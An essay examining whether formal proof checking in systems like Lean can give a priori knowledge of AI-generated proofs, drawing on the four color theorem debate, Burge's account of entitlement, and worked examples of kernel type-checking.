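# Whether formal proof checking can ground knowledge of AI-generated mathematics without empirical trust

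## The question and the terms it needs

Formal proof checking uses a computer program to test whether a mathematical proof, written out in full in an exact language, follows from its starting assumptions. AI systems now write such proofs at lengths nobody can read. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. A small program accepted the proof, which was roughly 17 million lines of code long according to the Hindustan Times article *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

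Suppose a number theorist wants to use that result in her own work. She has not read the proof and never will, but she knows that the program accepted it. Does she know the theorem by reason alone, as philosophers have traditionally thought people know mathematics? Or do her grounds include something she could learn only from experience, that a certain program on a certain machine works correctly? Philosophers have argued about this since the 1970s, when a computer helped to prove the four color theorem, and AI has made a once rare case common. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which sets out values for the field to keep, describes proof as the source of understanding and of the highest degree of certainty. According to ENTER.CO, in *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, the mathematician Daniel Litt called Alpöge's proof "exceedingly likely to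 be correct" and added that no human understands it yet. People usually use words like "likely" for well-supported hypotheses rather than for proved theorems.

### What a machine-checked proof is

An informal proof, the kind mathematicians publish, is an argument in ordinary language and symbols for readers who can fill the gaps. For example, the sum of two odd numbers is even because the numbers can be written as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, which add up to 2(a + b + 1). Any mathematician would accept this proof, although it skips the laws of arithmetic that permit rearranging the sum.

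A formal proof states every step in an artificial language with a fixed grammar. Each line must be an axiom (a statement the system takes as given), an earlier result, or the outcome of applying a rule from a fixed list. A formal version of the example contains the definition of "odd", the claim, the number a + b + 1 whose double should equal the sum, and a derivation of that equation from the laws of arithmetic. If a + b replaces a + b + 1, the proof fails because the double is 2 less than the sum. A mechanical procedure can detect this error without relying on a judgment about what is obvious.

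A proof assistant is software for writing and checking formal proofs. The best known are Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and HOL Light. De Moura (2025), the creator of Lean, compares working in it to playing an interactive game in which the screen shows what remains to be proved, the user makes a move, and the software updates the board or rejects the move. Most of the software exists for convenience. Only a small part, called the kernel, decides whether a finished proof is accepted.

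Most formal proofs in Lean build on Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems. The library can contain a statement long before anyone has proved it. Well over a year before Alpöge's announcement, Loeffler and Stoll reported in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) that they had stated the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib's language. They had also proved Dirichlet's theorem, which implies that evenly spaced sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on contain infinitely many primes. A statement and its proof are separate, and either can be wrong on its own. Mint reported in *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the Lean and Mathlib organisations vouching for Alpöge's work had certified both the statement and the proof.

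Writing formal proofs by hand is slow. Floris van Doorn of the University of Bonn told Spektrum, for *Beweisprüfer und KI*, that a single textbook page takes several days or even weeks, even when the library already has all the concepts. People still did it for proofs that hardly anyone but their author could judge. In 2020, for example, Fields medalist Peter Scholze asked the formalization community to check one of his. AI has made formalization faster. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in September 2026, formalizing and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours. Autoformalization is the translation of informal mathematics into formal mathematics by an AI system.

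An AI prover proposes a formal proof, and a checker accepts or rejects it. After a rejection the prover tries again, often using the error message as a guide, and nothing counts as proved until the checker accepts it. A language model works statistically and can make mistakes, whereas a checker such as Lean tests each deduction against the rules of logic, as Techno-Science explains in *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). This is especially useful when AI systems produce more than people can review. Gusev and Bernal Neira set swarms of coding agents to work on five areas of optimization theory and physical science, and estimated that a full review of the results would take the two of them months. With a checker, the number theorist has to trust the checker instead of the model that wrote the proof, and it matters what kind of trust that is.

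### Justification with and without experience

A priori justification does not rest on evidence from experience. Justification that does is called empirical, or a posteriori. *A Priori Justification and Knowledge*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a priori reasons as those that come from merely understanding or thinking about a proposition. In its example, thinking is enough to establish that 2 + 2 = 4, but it takes measurement to find out whether two quarts of any liquid added to two quarts of any other make four quarts. They do not when the liquids are water and carbon tetrachloride.

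Knowledge always depends partly on experience, since nobody is born knowing what "4" means. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *A Priori and A Posteriori* therefore makes an exception for the experience of learning the language. Philosophers distinguish experience that enables someone to think a thought from experience that serves as evidence for it, and only evidence makes the justification empirical. Christensen and Kornblith (1997), in *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori*, test for this difference by imagining that someone learns the experience was a hallucination. A student who proved the Pythagorean theorem with the help of a diagram is still justified if she hallucinated the diagram, but Ben, who believes there is a stop sign on the corner because Mary told him, loses his reason for believing it if he hallucinated her remark.

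One person can know a theorem a priori while another knows it empirically. Boghossian (2020), in *Williamson on the Distinction between the A Priori and the A Posteriori*, holds that someone who works through a proof knows the theorem a priori, while someone who accepts any part of it on authority knows it partly by testimony, and so a posteriori. Timothy Williamson had proposed an intermediate case, in which a mathematician lazily follows another author's written proof without deferring to her or working it out for himself. Williamson argued that seeing each line is then part of this reader's justification. Boghossian answers that a competent logician who already accepts "A" and "if A, then B" has justification for "B" before he reads the next line. That seems right for short steps. Either way, the number theorist has a weaker claim to a priori knowledge than Williamson's lazy reader, because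 she doesn't follow any lines of the proof.

Nor does all justification consist of reasons a person could cite. The philosopher Tyler Burge gave the name entitlement to the right to rely on a source, such as memory, without first having evidence that it is reliable. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)* explains, a person can have an entitlement without understanding it or having any access to it. The same encyclopedia, in *Epistemic Entitlement*, compares such rights to the right to vote, which an adult citizen has without earning it and even without knowing about it. (Burge keeps the word "justification" for the cases with reasons and calls the wider category "warrant". In the wider, everyday sense an entitled person has justification too.)

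On Burge's account, entitlement still requires the source to be reliable, though the person who relies on it need not know this or argue for it. Begby's review of Burge's *Cognition through Understanding* stresses that the mental machinery must actually work, but that claims about it are not premises in anyone's reasoning. A large part of the dispute over machine proofs is whether a computer's reliability could have the same standing. Michael Williams, objecting to a related theory of entitlement, argues that once somebody challenges a belief, the believer loses the right to it unless they can answer with reasons. People do ask how one knows that a kernel works. If Williams is correct, an entitlement to rely on the kernel would last only until someone asked this.

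A defeater is information that removes a person's justification for a belief. It may be evidence against the belief itself or a reason to doubt its source, as when someone learns that the light was too poor to see colours properly. The term "a priori" describes only where a justification comes from. A priori justification can still be defeated, and a person can have it for a false claim. For example, the claims that a cone of a thousand beans is a heap and that removing one bean from a heap leaves a heap both look true to anyone who understands them. But applying the second claim repeatedly to the cone implies that a single bean is a heap, so at least one of the claims is not true.

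### Three readings of "without empirical trust"

Someone who hopes that proof checking can deliver knowledge "without empirical trust" might be asking for any of three things:

- No empirical premise. Nothing known only from experience, such as "this computer is reliable", is part of the reason for believing the theorem.
- No physical dependence. The justification did not come through a physical process, in a brain or a computer, that could have gone wrong.
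- No possible empirical defeater. Nothing that anyone might learn from experience could take the justification away.

Before applying these terms to machines, it helps to apply them to a mathematician who writes a four-page proof by hand in one afternoon.

The mathematician depends on physical processes. Her brain carried out the steps, her pencil marks recorded the intermediate results, and she had to remember a lemma from page one when she reached page four. Any of these could have failed. Descartes raised this worry about long deductions, and Burge (1993) begins *Content Preservation* with his remarks. Burge sets aside the question of certainty but keeps the claim that such knowledge is a priori. He argues that all reasoning takes time and so has to use memory. If depending on physical processes ruled out a priori knowledge, nobody would ever have known a theorem a priori. The familiar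 objection that computers are physical devices and can break therefore does not yet distinguish the computer from the mathematician.

Her justification is also open to empirical defeat. In an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from John Hawthorne, a person works carefully through a proof and then gets evidence that he is mad, or that experts think the proof is probably mistaken. Similarly, if our mathematician learns that her new medication causes slips in reasoning, she should not stay confident until someone has rechecked her proof, even though it may be flawless. Some philosophers have nevertheless required a priori justification to be immune to empirical defeat. Philip Kitcher thought that such justification, if it existed, would entitle a person to "ignore empirical information about the type of world she inhabits", and Hilary Putnam tied it to truths that it is always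 rational to believe. The term can be used this way, but then neither ordinary proofs nor machine-checked ones provide a priori justification, and no question remains about the machine in particular.

The pencil proof does much better at meeting the demand for no empirical premise. Written out in full, her reasons are a lemma, some algebra and an induction; they do not include "my memory is reliable". Burge calls memory in this role purely preservative. By the definition Malmgren quotes in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, such a process "constitutes no element in a justification". It keeps a step available for later use, with whatever support the step already had.

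Christensen and Kornblith are not persuaded. They doubt that relying on a premise differs deeply from relying on a process whose reliability that premise asserts. They also object that, as psychologists find, people reconstruct what they remember, and background beliefs help to maintain a memory. In their example, Sophie and Sam both remember that the Vikings reached America before Columbus, and both have forgotten the good reasons they originally had. Sophie's memory survives because it fits with what she learned in an excellent course, while Sam's survives because it fits with a crackpot's book that he rereads and believes. Christensen and Kornblith judge that Sophie has justification and Sam does not. If they are right, the supporting beliefs contribute to the justification, so the justification is empirical when those beliefs are.

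This is a real difficulty for theorems people remember from years ago. It has less force for a lemma proved an hour earlier, and Christensen and Kornblith acknowledge that they have not shown that all remembered mathematics depends on empirical beliefs. So it is disputed whether a pencil proof avoids an empirical premise, whereas it plainly fails the other two demands. The empirical premise is therefore the open question, and human and machine-checked proofs might differ on it.

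It is not obvious whether knowledge that relies on the machine would be a priori or partly empirical. In 1993 Burge held that a person who takes a mathematician's word for a theorem can know it a priori, since speech carries a thought from one mind to another much as memory carries it from one hour to the next. In a postscript published in 2013 he withdrew this claim about testimony, but he still counted reliance on memory as a priori. He now says that the hearer's justification rests partly on the fact that somebody uttered the theorem, which the hearer learns through the senses, even if this empirical contribution is often minor. A kernel's verdict resembles both memory and testimony. The kernel goes through steps that the number theorist could not hold in her head, as memory does for a long proof, but she receives the result as a message on a screen, much as she would receive another person's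 word.

### What there is to check

Even if the best possible checker could give her a priori justification, she would still need to find out what this particular acceptance means. It means that a certain text is a proof of a certain formal statement, from certain axioms and by certain rules, provided that the trusted base worked. The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for an accepted proof to be a real one. For each of these five things (the text, the statement, the axioms, the rules and the trusted base), she can ask whether she is using a premise from experience or merely depending on something that could fail.

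1. The statement: whether the theorem in the proof assistant's language, with every definition it uses, says what mathematicians meant by the informal one. This is statement fidelity, and the kernel cannot test it, because the informal theorem is no part of its input.
2. The axioms: what the proof takes as given, and whether anyone has slipped in an assumption beyond the standard ones.
3. The kernel: whether it has a soundness bug, a programming error that lets it accept a proof of a falsehood. An independent kernel, which is a second program written separately, offers one safeguard. A verified checker offers another, since it comes with a machine-checked proof that it accepts only valid proofs.
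4. The machine: whether the hardware, and the software between it and the kernel, carried out the program as its authors wrote it.
5. The logic: whether the rules and the standard axioms deserve belief in the first place, which a program that merely applies them cannot establish.

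## Whether believing a computer's result rests on experience

For each of these five things, the number theorist has to determine whether it is a premise she draws from experience or something that merely has to work. Philosophers disagree about how to do this, and much of their writing on computers and proof concerns the four color theorem, proved in 1976.

### What Appel and Haken's computer did

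The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Wilson (2016), in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, traces the question to 1852, when Francis Guthrie was colouring the counties of a map. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem at the University of Illinois 124 years later, by their own count.

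The proof is by contradiction. If some maps need five colours, one of them has the fewest countries. Appel and Haken compiled a list of configurations, which are small clusters of adjoining countries, and proved that this smallest map would have to contain at least one of them. They also proved that every configuration on the list is "reducible", meaning that if the smallest map contained it, one could shrink the map at that spot, colour the smaller map with four colours, and use that colouring to four-colour the original. This contradicts the assumption that the original needs five colours, so no map needs five colours.

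People can check that the list is complete. Womack (1993), in *The Crucial Role of Proof*, quotes Appel and Haken's estimate that this would take a careful reader a month or two, and the referees did it from Appel and Haken's notes. The computer checked reducibility. A ring of countries surrounds each configuration, and the program tested whether each possible colouring of the ring could extend inward, if necessary after swapping two colours along a chain of countries. If colourings that differ only by renaming the colours count as one, a ring of 13 countries has 66,430 colourings and a ring of 14 has 199,291. Checking a single ring of 14 took about ten minutes, and the whole computation took more than 1,200 hours on an IBM 370-168. The referees could not repeat that by hand, so they used a second, independent program.

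Accounts differ on the number of configurations in the list. Appel and Haken started with 1,834 and removed redundant ones to reach 1,482, so the figure depends on which version an author means. Womack gives 1,478.

### Tymoczko's argument from reliability

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians had accepted a new kind of proof. They expect a proof to convince them and to be formalizable, he said, but they also expect it to be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can read it through and check all of it within a human lifetime. Nobody can do that for the reducibility computations. His argument, set out as premises and a conclusion, is this:

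1. Nobody can survey the proof that every configuration on the list is reducible.
2. Mathematicians therefore accept this lemma because a computer running a certain program gave that result.
3. The result supports the lemma only if the computer and the program are reliable, so their reliability is among the reasons for believing the lemma.
4. People know only from experience that the computer and the program are reliable.
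5. So mathematicians know the lemma, and with it the theorem, a posteriori.

Tymoczko compared the computer to Simon, an imaginary mathematical genius on Mars. Simon justifies his hardest steps by saying that the proof is too long to give but that he has verified it. His colleagues can reconstruct some of his results, but they trust him on the rest and write "Simon says" in their own papers. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer has the same logic, and that if it is more respectable, this is because people have evidence that computers are reliable, which no surveyable proof supplies. He also asked what mathematicians would do if a supercomputer reported that ordinary arithmetic is inconsistent and gave a proof too complex for anyone to follow. Most would presumably suspect the computer first, as they would an instrument that gave an incredible reading.

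Saul Kripke had made a similar point with a smaller example, in the 1970 lectures that became *Naming and Necessity*. A computer prints that a large number is prime, and nobody has done the calculation by hand. Kripke said that anyone who believes the printout relies on what they know about the laws of physics and the construction of the machine, so their evidence is a posteriori. He added that someone who did the calculation could know the same fact a priori. The number theorist could in principle come to know her theorem that way, by working through the 17 million lines. But she hasn't, and being able to do so in principle doesn't change the grounds she has now.

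Tymoczko's argument is weakest where it moves from "the output is worthless unless the computer is reliable" to "the computer's reliability is one of our reasons". A remembered lemma is also worthless unless memory is reliable, yet few people think that every long proof includes an unstated premise about the author's memory. Womack collects several early replies in this spirit. Paul Teller held that computers extend the means by which people survey proofs, as log tables and slide rules had, without changing the concept of proof. Israel Krakowski answered that the computer has surveyed the lemma, step by step. Margarita Levin imagined the population of China dividing up a huge calculation. No single person could survey it, but if Tymoczko would accept it as an ordinary proof, it is hard to see why he should reject the computer's, which differs only in the number of calculations and in who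 or what performs them.

These replies work well against the claim that the concept of proof has changed, but less well against the claim about knowledge. A mathematician who receives the total from a billion strangers is also taking something on trust, and it is still an open question what kind of trust that is.

### Whether hand calculation is empirical too

In 1980, Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker agreed with Tymoczko that believing a computer's result rests on experience, but denied that this is special to computers. They took his own example of a proof that people know a priori, Gauss's way of adding the numbers from 1 to 100. The numbers 1 to 50 go in one row, with 100 down to 51 beneath them. Each of the 50 columns adds up to 101, so the total is 50 times 101, or 5050. According to Detlefsen and Luker, anyone who accepts this total has to be sure of four things, which Womack lists: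 that the method is mathematically sound, that the program (here, the written or remembered instructions) implements it correctly, that the person or machine computing has followed the instructions, and that the reported result is the one actually obtained. At least the last two are facts about events in the physical world. Detlefsen and Luker concluded that most proofs containing a calculation rest on empirical considerations, and that Appel and Haken's proof simply contains more calculation.

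They anticipated the reply that a calculation consists of tiny steps, each obvious to the mind. They answered that the steps are supposed to be mechanical rather than obvious. A schoolchild who carries the one is manipulating marks on paper and need not see why she carries it.

If this is correct, the number theorist is no worse off than someone adding up a column of figures. But Detlefsen and Luker reach this conclusion by accepting the step in Tymoczko's argument that looked weak. They assume that a person doing a calculation must be sure of everything that has to go right in it, and that all of this is part of her grounds for the result. They treat physical dependence as if it were an empirical premise. They can therefore give computer and pencil calculations the same status only by making both empirical, so on their account neither can provide a priori knowledge.

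There is a good reason not to concede that the person adding up Gauss's columns needs the premise "I have followed the instructions correctly". If she did, she would have to infer 5050 from it, and she could make a mistake in that inference too. She would then need another premise that she had drawn the inference correctly, then another inference, and so on without end. So anyone who reasons must at some point rely on a process without a premise about it. The dispute is then over which processes a person may rely on in this way, and whether a computer can be one of them.

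### Burge's extension from memory to computers

Tyler Burge thought that knowledge of a computer's result need not rest on experience. *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998) extends his account of memory to other people and then to machines, and a reader can accept or reject each step separately.

Burge starts with memory. On his view, memory keeps a proved lemma available without adding a premise about memory to the proof. Duede and Davey (2024), who defend Burge's conclusion in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, point out that if it did add such a premise, mathematical papers would have to be full of claims about what their authors remember.

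Burge then generalizes from memory to the other resources that reasoning draws on, such as eyesight when someone reads a proof. His principle is that "resources for rationality are, other things equal, to be believed", meaning that a person is entitled to rely on each of them unless there is a defeater. Duede and Davey contrast this with trusting a thermometer, which involves more than reasoning and so requires empirical grounds.

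Burge argues that people have a default right to accept what others tell them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* sets out his argument in three claims, each of which he takes to be a priori: speech and writing indicate thought, thought indicates a rational source, and one can rely on a rational source to present the truth. An example from Graham (2018), in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, shows how this was supposed to yield a priori knowledge of mathematics. Sally has worked out that 65,537 is prime, and she tells Rick, who knows nothing about the number's divisors. Rick's own warrant, which Burge calls proprietary, is only the right to take an intelligible statement as true unless there is reason not to. His knowledge also depends on Sally's calculation, which belongs to what Burge calls the extended body of warrant. Burge held at the time that if everything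 in both is a priori, Rick knows a priori that 65,537 is prime, even though he could not defend the claim.

The last step of the argument replaces Sally with a computer. The output of Appel and Haken's program is intelligible and presents something as true, and the program reached it by reasoning that Appel and Haken might have carried out themselves. So, Burge argued, people who read the printout have a default a priori right to accept it. They depend on the program's calculation as Rick depends on Sally's. They lose this right if they learn that the machine was malfunctioning, but they do not need prior evidence that it was working. On this view, Tymoczko was wrong to count the computer's reliability among the reasons for the lemma, and the person in Kripke's example who believes a computer's result that a number is prime need not appeal to the laws of physics.

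Burge's argument for accepting what people say is harder to apply to a computer than to Sally, because it depends on people being rational. A printout from a 1970s program comes from a rational mind only indirectly, through the people who designed the program. The argument therefore also needs a connection between the designers' reasoning and what the machine did, and Burge's critics had already objected to the easier case of one person telling another something.

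### Objections to a priori knowledge from someone's word

In *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori*, Christensen and Kornblith compare Ben learning from Mary that it is three o'clock with Ben learning it from a clock. In both cases he perceives a conventional sign for the time and immediately forms a belief, with no conscious inference about the sign or its source. On Burge's view, perception supplies justification when Ben looks at the clock but only triggers his understanding when Mary speaks. Christensen and Kornblith can find no difference between the cases that would support this. Anyone who calls both beliefs a priori will soon have to say the same of beliefs formed by reading thermometers and compasses, and then of a biologist's belief about the structure of a virus seen in an electron micrograph. The number theorist looking at her screen seems at least as similar to Ben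 reading the clock as to Ben listening to Mary.

Malmgren argued that perception plays a larger part in justifying beliefs based on testimony than Burge allowed. Burge had stressed that hearers perceive sounds but understand contents, so that what they perceive differs from what they come to believe. Malmgren replied that the same difference is common in ordinary empirical belief. Someone who sees a light on in a professor's office concludes that the professor is in, without seeing the professor, and perception is plainly part of the grounds for that conclusion. Malmgren also argued that people know that *somebody* asserted a theorem because they know, by sight or hearing, that a particular person did.

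Graham answers both points on Burge's behalf. Burge never claimed that perception supports a belief only when the two have the same content, and he could agree that the belief about the professor is empirical, because it rests on an inference. As for the speaker, a hearer may learn through understanding alone that someone has asserted the theorem, and through perception who it was. The right to accept what one is told covers all speakers, so in the basic case the speaker's identity does not matter.

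That defence fails for kernels, though it may be fair for people. A message saying that a proof contains no errors is strong evidence if a kernel produced it, but no evidence if it came from a two-line script that prints the same message for any input. The number theorist therefore has to know which program produced the message, and she can learn that only from experience.

Burge also compared a speaker's words to a diagram that helps a student follow a proof without serving as evidence. He imagined, too, beings who pass assertions directly into one another's minds without using the senses. If they could know a priori that someone had asserted something, perhaps perception is only the way humans happen to receive assertions.

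Burge withdrew the claim about testimony because, as Graham reports, he came to think that justification depends on how a competence actually works in the creatures that have it. Humans understand one another by perceiving utterances reliably, so reliable perception is part of what justifies them in believing what they are told, even if telepaths could do without it. The comparison with diagrams also fails, because a listener who mishears has not learned what she was told, whereas a student can get a valid proof from a badly drawn triangle. Burge now calls the default justification for believing what others say "empirical, but barely empirical".

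Graham does not discuss whether the claim about computers falls with the claim about testimony, but it seems that it must, because Burge's right to accept a printout was a special case of the right to accept what is presented as true. If a number theorist misreads an error message as a success, she has no grounds for her theorem, however sound the kernel is. A number theorist who relies on the checker is therefore in the listener's position, not the student's, and by the later Burge's account her knowledge of the theorem is at least barely empirical.

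If the only empirical element in relying on a kernel were the need to read a line of text, machine-checked mathematics would be about as empirical as mathematics done with a notebook, which is little cause for concern. A mathematician who finds "Lemma 2, proved" in her own notebook, and uses it without going over the proof again, also has to read the line correctly. The more important question is whether relying on a kernel also takes more substantial empirical support, such as evidence that the kernel is reliable. Burge supplied a test for this in 1993, in a remark that Malmgren quotes. He wrote that if a person has to rely on empirical knowledge to *justify* accepting a source's word, she does not know the thing a priori, even if the source does.

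### Transparent and opaque programs

Duede and Davey argue that, to pass that test, a program has to be mathematically transparent to the people who rely on it. They borrow two conditions from the philosopher Kathleen Creel. A system is algorithmically transparent if people know and can understand the procedure it follows. It is structurally transparent if they can survey its code and see how the code carries out that procedure. According to Duede and Davey, Appel and Haken's program met both conditions. At any moment of those 1,200 hours, Appel and Haken could in principle have said which configuration the machine was working on and what it was doing with it. They could therefore regard the machine as doing their own reasoning for them, only faster and without getting tired.

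A trained neural network is different. Duede and Davey imagine a mathematician who trains one on a large set of graphs, some known to be reducible and some known not to be. The network classifies every test case correctly and has no known errors. She then gives it Appel and Haken's list, and it classifies every graph as reducible. She can tell which graph it is processing at any time and print out all its weights, but no one can say *how* it decides. So she cannot regard it as carrying out her reasoning. Its track record gives her strong inductive support for the four color theorem, the kind a good instrument gives.

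Duede and Davey take from Burge the example of a human genius whose explanations nobody can follow, and they put him in the same category. They also deny that such a genius can give people mathematical knowledge at all, however good his record, though they admit it is unclear whether Burge would agree. That seems too strict, because if the genius had been right ten thousand times in a row, his colleagues would plausibly know that his next theorem was true, though not a priori.

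Opaque systems can still contribute to a priori knowledge if people can check their output. In one of Duede and Davey's examples, researchers used a language model to look for large cap sets, which are sets of points with coordinates 0, 1 or 2 in which no three different points add up to zero modulo 3. The largest set previously known in eight dimensions had 496 points. The model wrote and rewrote programs until one produced a set of 512. Duede and Davey say that a mathematician can easily check this set by hand and so know a priori that it is a cap set. But without some clever use of symmetry, she would have to go through 130,816 pairs of points and check each time whether the set contains the third point that completes a zero sum. Most people would leave that to a ten-line program, and then it matters again whether the computation is transparent.

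Proof checking extends this argument to proofs from opaque models. Suppose such a model writes a purported proof in a formal language, and the proof is too long for anyone to read. A separate program can test whether it starts from axioms and whether each later line follows by a permitted rule. A person could do any one of these tests, and someone who understands the program could say at any moment which inference it was testing and against which rule. On Duede and Davey's view, such a checker mechanizes human proof-checking, just as Appel and Haken's program mechanized human graph theory. Those who rely on it know a priori that a correct proof exists, and so (given that the axioms are true and the rules sound) that the theorem is true. The model's opacity no longer matters, just as it doesn't matter that a proof came to someone in a dream once she has checked it.

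The argument is attractive, and it explains why a kernel's acceptance is a better reason to believe a theorem than a language model's statement that its proof is correct. But it leaves an awkward question about testing. Duede and Davey grant that people had to run many tests to establish that the computer and program worked as they should. They hold that once the testing is over, the transparent process alone is the ground for the theorem, and the tests are not part of it.

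Whether tests remain part of a person's grounds for belief depends on why the person needed them. Malmgren gives a case in which empirical evidence does remain part of the grounds. Professor X tells you a theorem, and professor Y warns you that X is highly unreliable. Later you catch Y spreading lies about X. You may now believe the theorem again, but only because of what you found out about Y, so your knowledge is no longer a priori. Programmers expect new software to contain mistakes, and anyone who shares that expectation has a standing reason for doubt, much like Y's warning. If tests remove that doubt, they become part of the person's grounds. Whether the bugs already found in kernels amount to such a warning is a separate question. Transparency provides another way to remove the doubt. A person who reads the code and works out that it can accept only valid steps has answered the doubt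 by reasoning, and no longer needs the tests for that purpose.

### To whom a kernel is transparent

Much therefore depends on whether anyone has that relation to a real kernel. The checker that Duede and Davey describe resembles an exercise from a logic class, in which each step applies a familiar rule. Real kernels are more complicated. Lean's kernel, for example, must check whether two long expressions compute to the same thing, and it takes shortcuts to do so quickly. Logicians understand the procedure, and the code is short enough for a determined specialist to read. To the few who have read it, the kernel is probably about as transparent as Appel and Haken's program was to its authors.

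That comparison slightly overstates how transparent the computation was in the 1970s. John Koch, then a graduate student, wrote some of the early programs for testing reducibility. The philosopher Michael Resnik thought it likely that nobody involved knew all the mathematics, computing, electronics and physics needed to explain fully why the computation counted as evidence. Someone can also know that a program is transparent to the people who wrote it without understanding it themselves. In the later version of their paper, Duede and Davey write that the computer verified that each of the 1,834 graphs could be coloured with four colours. Their earlier draft correctly states that the computer had to show that the graphs were reducible, which is far harder than colouring them. The slip does not damage their argument.

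The number theorist is in that second-hand position. She has not read the kernel's code and knows its rules only roughly. People she has good reason to trust have told her that the kernel is small, that experts have studied it and that it works. In their draft, Duede and Davey deal with readers like her by supposing, following Burge, that a priori justification can pass from one person to another by testimony. If so, Appel and Haken's report would give everyone else the same justification that the program gave them. But Burge withdrew that claim. Without it, the experts may be able to treat the kernel as an extension of their own reasoning, but the number theorist relies on the experts, and her grounds are their reputation and the kernel's record.

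She *could* study the kernel, but she does not yet have the justification that studying it would give her. Kripke's point about the prime number applies here too. The kernel still has a real advantage over the network, because anyone with the training and the patience can study it, whereas nobody can make the network's weights intelligible by reading them. This gives her reason to think that the experts' trust is well founded.

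Suppose, then, that she learns the rules, reads the code and satisfies herself that it accepts only valid steps. She now has a reason to trust the program that doesn't come from anybody's track record. But she still has to believe that her machine ran this program, not an altered copy, and that the hardware executed it correctly. The comparison with memory fails here, because people choose software, install it and wonder whether they have the right version, and they do none of this with their memories. When they choose one program over another, they need reasons. Burge could reply that reasons for choosing a source differ from reasons for believing what one gets from it, as when someone picks a textbook by its reputation and then follows its proofs for herself. But the textbook's reader follows the steps, while the kernel's user never sees them, so her belief in the result continues to depend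 on her belief that she ran the right program.

Burge's 1993 test therefore gives a workable standard for the statement, the axioms, the kernel, the machine and the logic. Suppose someone asks the number theorist why she accepts one of them. Experience supplies a premise if she has to cite tests, track records, other people's word or the identity of a file, but not if she can answer with reasoning she has gone through herself, even though her brain and eyes had to work. At present she would have to cite such evidence for the kernel. With enough study she could replace much of it with her own reasoning, which she could never do for the model that found the proof.

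## What a proof kernel checks

The number theorist has to learn what the kernel does before she can replace some of her trust in it with her own reasoning. She can do the core of its work by hand. Lean's kernel takes a statement and a proof, both written in the same small formal language, and checks whether the proof proves the statement. This is possible because the language treats statements as types and proofs as objects of those types.

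A type is a kind of thing, as in programming. The number 3 has type ℕ, the type of natural numbers, and the function that doubles a number has type ℕ → ℕ, because it takes a natural number and returns one. The notation a : A means a has type A. The Lean Language Reference's *The Type System* suggests thinking of types as sets and terms (the expressions of the language) as their elements.

In Lean a proposition is also a type, and its elements are its proofs. A false proposition is a type with no elements. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, so the same arrow can stand for both functions and implication. Proving a proposition therefore means producing an element of that type, as Paulson (2017) explains in *Computational Logic*.

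### A proof to check by hand

Three rules are enough for a first example.

- Assumption: a variable has the type that someone gave it when introducing it.
- Application: from f : A → B and a : A, conclude f a : B.
- Function: if e : B follows from the assumption x : A, conclude (λx : A. e) : A → B. The expression λx : A. e stands for the function that takes x to e.

If A and B are types of numbers, the application rule means that a function from A to B, applied to an input of type A, gives an output of type B. If they are propositions, it means that a proof of "A implies B" and a proof of A together give a proof of B. Logicians call this modus ponens. For propositions, the function rule is the practice of assuming A, deriving B and concluding that A implies B.

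Take the statement p → ((p → q) → q), which says that if p is true, then q is true if p implies it. Someone offers this term as a proof:

λh : p. λk : (p → q). k h

The check goes from the inside out.

1. h : p, by assumption.
2. k : p → q, by assumption.
3. k h : q, by application, from lines 2 and 1.
4. (λk : (p → q). k h) : (p → q) → q, by the function rule, which uses up the assumption k.
5. (λh : p. λk : (p → q). k h) : p → ((p → q) → q), by the function rule, which uses up the assumption h.

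The type in line 5 matches the statement symbol for symbol, so the proof is correct. If the term had ended in h k instead of k h, the check would have failed at line 3, because the application rule needs a function on the left and h is only a proof of p. The checker never has to search, because the shape of the term determines which rule to apply next.

Mathematics also includes statements about all numbers. A proof of "for every x in A, B(x)" is a function that takes any a : A to a proof of B(a). Given a proof of "for every n, n + 0 = n", the application rule with input 7 gives a proof of 7 + 0 = 7. The same rule covers both modus ponens and the step from a general claim to an instance. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024), which presents a second checker for Lean written in Lean, states the core of the logic in thirteen rules of this kind.

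### Two plus two, and when two expressions count as the same

In the first example the type that the checker worked out was identical to the statement. Usually it isn't, and the kernel then has to compute. Lean builds the natural numbers from 0 and a successor function suc, so that 2 is suc (suc 0), and it defines addition so that two equations hold:

a + 0 = a

a + suc n = suc (a + n)

With these anyone can work out 2 + 2:

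2 + suc (suc 0) = suc (2 + suc 0) = suc (suc (2 + 0)) = suc (suc 2) = 4

A formal proof of 2 + 2 = 4 need not contain the calculation. It can be the short term refl 4, where refl a is a proof that a = a. The kernel works out that refl 4 has the type 4 = 4, but the statement to be proved is 2 + 2 = 4. It connects the two with the conversion rule, which says that if e : A and A ≡ B, then e : B. Here ≡ means definitional equality. Roughly, two expressions are definitionally equal if unfolding definitions and computing makes them the same. The kernel computes that 2 + 2 becomes 4 and accepts the proof.

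Definitional equality is narrower than ordinary equality. For an unknown number n, the first equation defining addition reduces n + 0 to n. But neither defining equation applies to 0 + n, because n is not written as 0 or as a successor. 0 + n = n is still true, but proving it requires induction, and the proof term has to contain that induction.

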